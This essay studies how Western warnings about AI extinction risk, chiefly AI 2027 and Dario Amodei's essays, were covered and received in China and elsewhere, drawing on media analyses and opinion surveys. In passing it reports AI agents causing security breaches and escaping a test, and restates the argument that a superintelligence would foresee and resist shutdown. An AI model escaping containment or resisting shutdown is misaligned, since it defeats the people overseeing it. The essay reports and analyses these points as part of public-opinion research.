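
An article by AI Era, a technology account on the messaging app WeChat, also appeared on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline listed eight milestones between late 2025 and December 2027 and left out China. Someone else posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's creators on the video site Bilibili. The excerpt ended before the parts about the race with China and about misalignment, so it also left out most of the explanation of why AI might kill people.

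The most faithful retelling was a short post, with 24 views, that called *AI 2027* science fiction. That label may have let the writer mention Taiwan and the theft of American models, but it also gave readers an excuse not to take the forecast seriously.

On Zhihu, many people objected to China being cast as the antagonist, and one called the scenario "full of anti-China sentiments". Some dismissed it as half science fiction or suspected it was meant to influence American policy. But one commenter took it more seriously because Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had made accurate predictions before.

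### Sixty-one sources on four essays

A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI later studied a much larger collection of 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays (AI Frontiers, *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, 2026). The essays were *AI 2027*, Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", and "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. All four predict superintelligence within a few years.

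The fellow classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning that they took no position on the essay, and described the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic. Some sources clearly fit that description. AI Era called Amodei "gentle and elegant", and a Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car goes over a cliff. But a neutral source isn't necessarily serious or sympathetic, since a technology account may summarise a foreign essay just to have something to publish. Several of the items from April 2025 also gave the same wrong page count for *AI 2027*, 76 instead of 71, which suggests that their writers copied from one another and that twenty articles may reflect the judgement of far fewer than twenty people.

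The two studies disagree about how much attention the essays got:

| | April 2025 study | May 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Nine items on *AI 2027* | 61 sources on four essays, over 20 of them on *AI 2027* |
| Attention | Low for most items | Probably over 1 million readers for *AI 2027* |
| Reaction | Mixed, with many complaints of bias against China | 85% of sources neutral |

Timing explains some of the difference. The first group counted views within about two weeks and had no readership figures for Sina Finance or The Paper. The later study covered more than a year and included WeChat accounts with millions of followers. Views of Zhihu discussions about *AI 2027* grew much less, to nearly 200,000, so most of the additional readers must have come from elsewhere.

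The difference in tone probably has more to do with who was speaking. Most of the complaints about bias came from people replying on Zhihu, whereas a count of sources mostly reflects the people who write articles, who may be neutral even when their readers are furious.

### The missing paragraph

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the 61 sources mentioned it. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% (about four sources) for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation referred to "large state entities" instead of the party.

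AI Frontiers considers several explanations. Writers may censor themselves to protect their accounts, editors may cut what looks risky, or readers may find new technology more interesting than geopolitics. A state order seems unlikely, because all four originals are freely accessible in China and some sources discussed the country's role openly.

Self-censorship explains much better than audience interest why someone would translate nearly all of a long essay but drop one paragraph about the party. It also fits the earlier study, which found more discussion of China on personal blogs and small video channels than on the big platforms, though one blogger still took the precaution of calling the country "East Big". Audience interest could explain why a short summary skips the race with China. The published text doesn't show whether the writer or an editor made a particular cut.

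Such cuts remove a source of offence and may help Chinese readers consider the risk more calmly. But they also weaken the fifth step of the extinction argument, that countries need an agreement. American companies often say they can't stop because China would overtake them, and readers who aren't told about this race have no reason to think a treaty is necessary.

### What Chinese people think about the risk

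In April 2024, two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed 1,028 students there and at Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious universities. The students ranked misaligned AI last among five possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. This low ranking isn't unique to China. AI also came last in the American survey from which the question was taken, where 4% thought it the most likely cause and 42% chose nuclear war.

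The same students, who had put extinction last on one list, ranked it higher when they compared it with other dangers of AI. Surveillance got the most first-place votes, at 27%, and existential risk came second, ahead of misinformation and inequality. Results elsewhere have also depended on what else people could choose.

Other answers were less encouraging for campaigners. Only 17% of the students agreed that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, while 64% disagreed. More opposed a six-month pause (43%) than supported one (35%). But 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI. These were elite students who answered for a small payment more than two years ago, so their views don't represent China as a whole.

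An older study also found public concern about AI in China. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao (2022) summarises an analysis, conducted with Kristin Shi-Kupfer, of posts on WeChat and Zhihu. Academics, journalists and people in industry dominated the WeChat posts and wrote mostly about privacy, bias and responsibility. Zhihu's users were mainly ordinary people and individual IT professionals, who worried more about jobs and the future of humanity. Mao attributes some of this to science fiction. The research predates ChatGPT, but it suggests that concern about humanity's future can arise without foreign campaigns.

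The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (March 2026) examined why China seemed so cheerful about AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Chinese people use free chatbots, ride in driverless taxis and consult AI medical assistants to avoid long hospital queues. Many have also seen technology transform their families' lives within a generation. These are good reasons to expect benefits from AI, but we can't infer from them what people think about superintelligence. Most of the students were optimistic about AI but still wanted it regulated.

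### September 2026 in China

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *Global Times*, a nationalist Chinese newspaper under Communist Party control, reported that researchers at the company feared AI might destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates part of the report, which relayed the warning without mocking it.

Four days later, an editorial in the same newspaper called Amodei's new essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). The same day, a Foreign Ministry spokesman dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026).

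Amodei's essay of 12 September came in between, and it combined a call to slow down with a demand that the United States hold China back. According to AP's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger". He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China. The contrast suggests that Chinese state media will carry a warning about extinction but oppose one paired with a call for export controls. This inference rests on only two articles, and the editorial appeared ten days before Donald Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, when both governments had reason to take a firm line.

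Amodei's earlier essay had also supported export controls and attacked the party, yet Chinese technology writers wrote about it favourably in January. They could summarise the risks and leave out those points. By September Amodei's proposal was an issue between governments, and the state media responded to the same points those writers had left out. In May AI Frontiers had inferred that China had no coherent official narrative about such AI. That may have been right then, but by mid-September it was much less true of Amodei's proposals.

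People who work on AI in China were also unimpressed. The engineers and safety specialists Liza Lin spoke to for *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (2026) knew about the existential risks but saw loss of control as an American problem for now. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Lin that Amodei's proposal looked hypocritical from China because he supports export controls that were already slowing the country down. Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese AI might not yet be powerful enough to cause the catastrophes Americans feared. But Lin notes that agents from both American and Chinese laboratories had caused security breaches that summer, which makes it hard to argue that the problem is only American.

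Some Chinese technologists fear that a few companies will control the best AI. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, predicted in a viral post on 13 September that society would end up either communist or like *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game in which corporations rule. Liu especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and compared that prospect to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, found overwhelming support for Liu on the social networks Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, where some users called Amodei's warnings alarmist. Yet Liu's reason for carrying on was that other companies would build the same models if DeepSeek slowed down. MIRI's campaign, which warns of extinction rather than corporate control, attributes the same excuse to the American companies.

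China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay about the dangers of AI that same weekend. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, reports that the essay put deepfakes and influence operations first, then cyber threats, and never mentioned extinction.

The idea of a machine that nobody can switch off may also sound less plausible in China, where people have watched the state lock down whole cities. The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) imagines Beijing responding to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. The campaigners' third step is meant to answer this, because a superintelligence would foresee the shutdown and try to prevent it. A message for Chinese readers would need to explain that step in more detail than one for Americans, perhaps with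 the example of agents that had already escaped from a test.

Even so, the US and Chinese governments agreed at the Trump–Xi meeting to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to Central News Agency's *紐時：中國對AI末日論存疑 認為是發展國家的強大力量* (2026). Officials can want to be told about a runaway system even if they don't think it would cause human extinction.

### Who delivers the warning

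Chinese readers can get these ideas from Chinese scientists as well as from Anthropic. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes three prominent researchers who discuss the risks mostly in Chinese, often in speeches to Chinese audiences. Huang Tiejun, a former president of the Beijing Academy of AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines that were still rudimentary.

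Their views only partly match the campaigners'. Huang later argued for building stronger shields rather than blunting the spear, which is closer to doing more safety research than to stopping AI development. Experts in China avoid contradicting the party in public, so their silence on a subject is hard to interpret. But they can speak more freely where the party hasn't settled its position, and nobody can accuse them of working for an American company that wants to keep its lead.

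A panel in Washington offers some evidence that including Chinese participants helps the message's reception. On 29 April 2026, Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion of existential risk at which Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance spoke by video. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*, Wong (2026) used the panel as a starting point for proposing joint tests of dangerous models. A prominent Chinese commentary, which several sites republished, stressed Sanders's fears and his proposal for a treaty like those on nuclear weapons. However, the terms of the offer may matter as much as who makes it. Sanders wanted an agreement between equals, while Amodei, in his September essay, wanted democracies to stay ahead.

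An experiment could separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the proposed policy. Researchers could show Chinese readers the same extinction warning, credited to either Amodei or Huang and ending with a call for either a mutual pause or export controls. Without such a test, campaigners would be sensible to use a Chinese messenger and leave out export controls.

### Fear of extinction in other countries

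Most multi-country surveys measure how people feel about AI in general, which is a poor guide to their views on extinction risk. YouGov asked about extinction directly in several Western countries in August 2025, before the incidents of 2026. Given a list of possible causes, only 9% to 16% of people in each country put robots or AI among the three most likely.

In June 2026 the polling firm Public First published a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry (GZERO Media, 2026). A year earlier, AI had ranked low in Seismic's five-country survey. Concern may have grown, but the surveys also covered different countries and listed different concerns, and people asked about the next five years are more likely to choose a technology they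 expect to improve.

Loss of human control was among the most common fears in the Public First survey, along with job losses and misuse. GZERO Media reported that many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". People can fear this without expecting to die, and it may be the concern on which campaigners and the public agree most. The poll also found a growing gap between advanced and emerging economies, with worries about white-collar and entry-level jobs especially strong in advanced economies.

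Surveys of general mood about AI cover more countries. In Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Respondents often felt both excited and nervous.

| Country or average | Excited by products that use AI | Nervous or anxious about them |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 29% | 62% |
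| Japan | 47% | 31% |
| 32-country average | – | 50% |

The British figures come from Ipsos' *The British reserve* and the Japanese ones from PR Times' *45% of Japanese Respondents Say AI Has Significantly Changed Their Daily Lives* (2026).

Another 2025 survey, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, covered 25 countries and let people choose a middle answer. According to New Space Economy's summary, a median of 34% of people across those countries were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Many people who would be counted as optimists or pessimists if there were no middle answer are apparently undecided, and campaigners might hope to reach them.

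These polls include countries where people speak Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Hindi or French, but they measure attitudes to AI, not reactions to a campaign. They don't show how French people reacted to Pause IA's march in Paris, or whether the Horizonte IA briefing has alarmed anyone in Brazil. They also have some large gaps in language coverage, since Public First polled no Arabic-speaking country and its Indian respondents are not a sample of Hindi speakers. A count of coverage like the Chinese one would be an easy way to start, since it mainly needs a few well-known essays and someone who reads the language.

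### The same question in other words

Survey results from different countries are comparable only if people answered the same question, and translation makes this uncertain. A survey of Chinese students used several questions from American polls. It translated "transformative AI", which usually means future systems that would remake society, as "frontier AI", a more familiar Chinese phrase that normally refers to the most advanced systems. The wording was meant to get the same answer from a person in either language. But someone who thinks of the latest chatbot may see less danger than someone who thinks of a system that would remake society.

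Differences in answer options and translation also make the surveys hard to compare. The extinction question put to Chinese students closely followed a YouGov question, but YouGov had asked Americans how likely the outcome was, while the students agreed or disagreed with a statement that it was possible. The students' 17% is much lower than the 44% of Americans who answered at least "somewhat likely" and the same as the share who answered "very likely", but neither comparison is very informative because the answer options differ. The English version of the Ipsos survey uses the word "nervous" where an English text of the Japanese results uses "anxious", which doesn't mean quite the same thing.

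Even with a perfect translation, countries that share a language may need different versions of a campaign. Taiwan and mainland China both use Chinese, but Taiwan's Central News Agency could quote the technology writer Afra Wang on how hard it would be to persuade the Chinese Communist Party, with its powerful hold on society, to fear an AI that runs on a computer. Publishing that remark would be riskier for a mainland editor. Spanish speakers in Spain, Mexico and the United States would write to different governments. A petition can use much the same Spanish in all three countries, but its examples and its request may have to change.

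A proper comparison would vary the language within a country, for instance by randomly giving bilingual people in Singapore a warning in English or Chinese. Giving the Chinese version to people in China as well would show the effect of country more clearly.

### Why some countries worry less

Trust in government is one plausible reason. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reported that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with an international average of 54%. The figure was 76% in Indonesia and 81% in Singapore. Southeast Asians were also among the most optimistic about AI. Some Chinese parents told The New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the government would not allow anything harmful.

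The link may run both ways, since people who like AI may also find it easy to believe that their government can manage it. The finding that 85% of Chinese students wanted state regulation is also hard to interpret. Chinese surveys seldom ask whether the government should regulate something, so nobody knows how many students would have said the same about other technologies. But the American figure does suggest that parts of the campaigns won't work in other countries. The message that companies are out of control and the authorities are doing nothing suits Americans who already suspect this, whereas in Indonesia it would first have to persuade the three in four people who trust the authorities.

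Economic hope may also help explain why the message is received differently across countries. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, an earlier survey of 30 countries, connects excitement about AI with people's economic outlook. In China, this hope is accompanied by an old fear of being weak. An essay published by openDemocracy traces that fear to the Opium Wars, when foreign powers plundered a country that had been slow to industrialise. To someone who learned that lesson at school, a call to slow down AI sounds like asking China to become weak again.

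Japan fits this pattern less well. It is a rich country that industrialised long ago, yet more people there are excited about AI than anxious. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that trust had risen in Japan as more people used ChatGPT and Gemini. Perhaps people come to like what they find useful, which is also part of *The New York Times*'s explanation for China. But Morning Consult also found that Americans were becoming more negative about AI even as they found more uses for it.

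Censorship affects what people in China say about AI. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026) attributes the lack of public resistance to "control, not consent". Wang lists articles that the authorities removed, including one that called China an "AI island" and one that warned of worse creative work. The authorities also deleted a law professor's posts about state surveillance. China has no independent unions, digital rights groups or parents' organisations that could turn private worries into public pressure. Groups like ControlAI and PauseAI could not work openly there as they do in Britain, and readers alarmed by *AI 2027* have no elected opposition to write to.

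But none of the deleted articles on Wang's list was about extinction. Chinese readers could find warnings about it on major sites all year, and complaints about scams and lost jobs circulate too. Censorship therefore better explains the lack of a movement than a lack of belief. It also can't explain the mood in Japan, where the press is free. Some of the Chinese doubters sound much like Western ones. In *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (Zhou, 2026), a Chinese technology newsletter interprets the American alarm as a struggle over who gets to define danger and write the rules, and David Sacks has made a similar argument in the US.

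English-speaking countries may be the exception in distrusting AI. Morning Consult finds distrust "almost entirely concentrated" in the richer English-speaking countries. Net trust (the share of people who trust AI minus the share who don't) averages about +50 points in Africa, South America and Asia. Social Europe reports a similar divide in a poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries, with attitudes differing more by geography than by ideology.

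Distrust of AI has not spread through Africa and Asia in the same way as in the United States and Britain. Most campaign material is in English, but that is not enough to explain the difference, because many people in Nigeria, India and Singapore also read English. American and British audiences had other reasons to distrust AI, including threats to office jobs and, in the United States, new data centres. Campaigners who translate a message that works on those audiences are using it in places where fewer people were already angry about AI.
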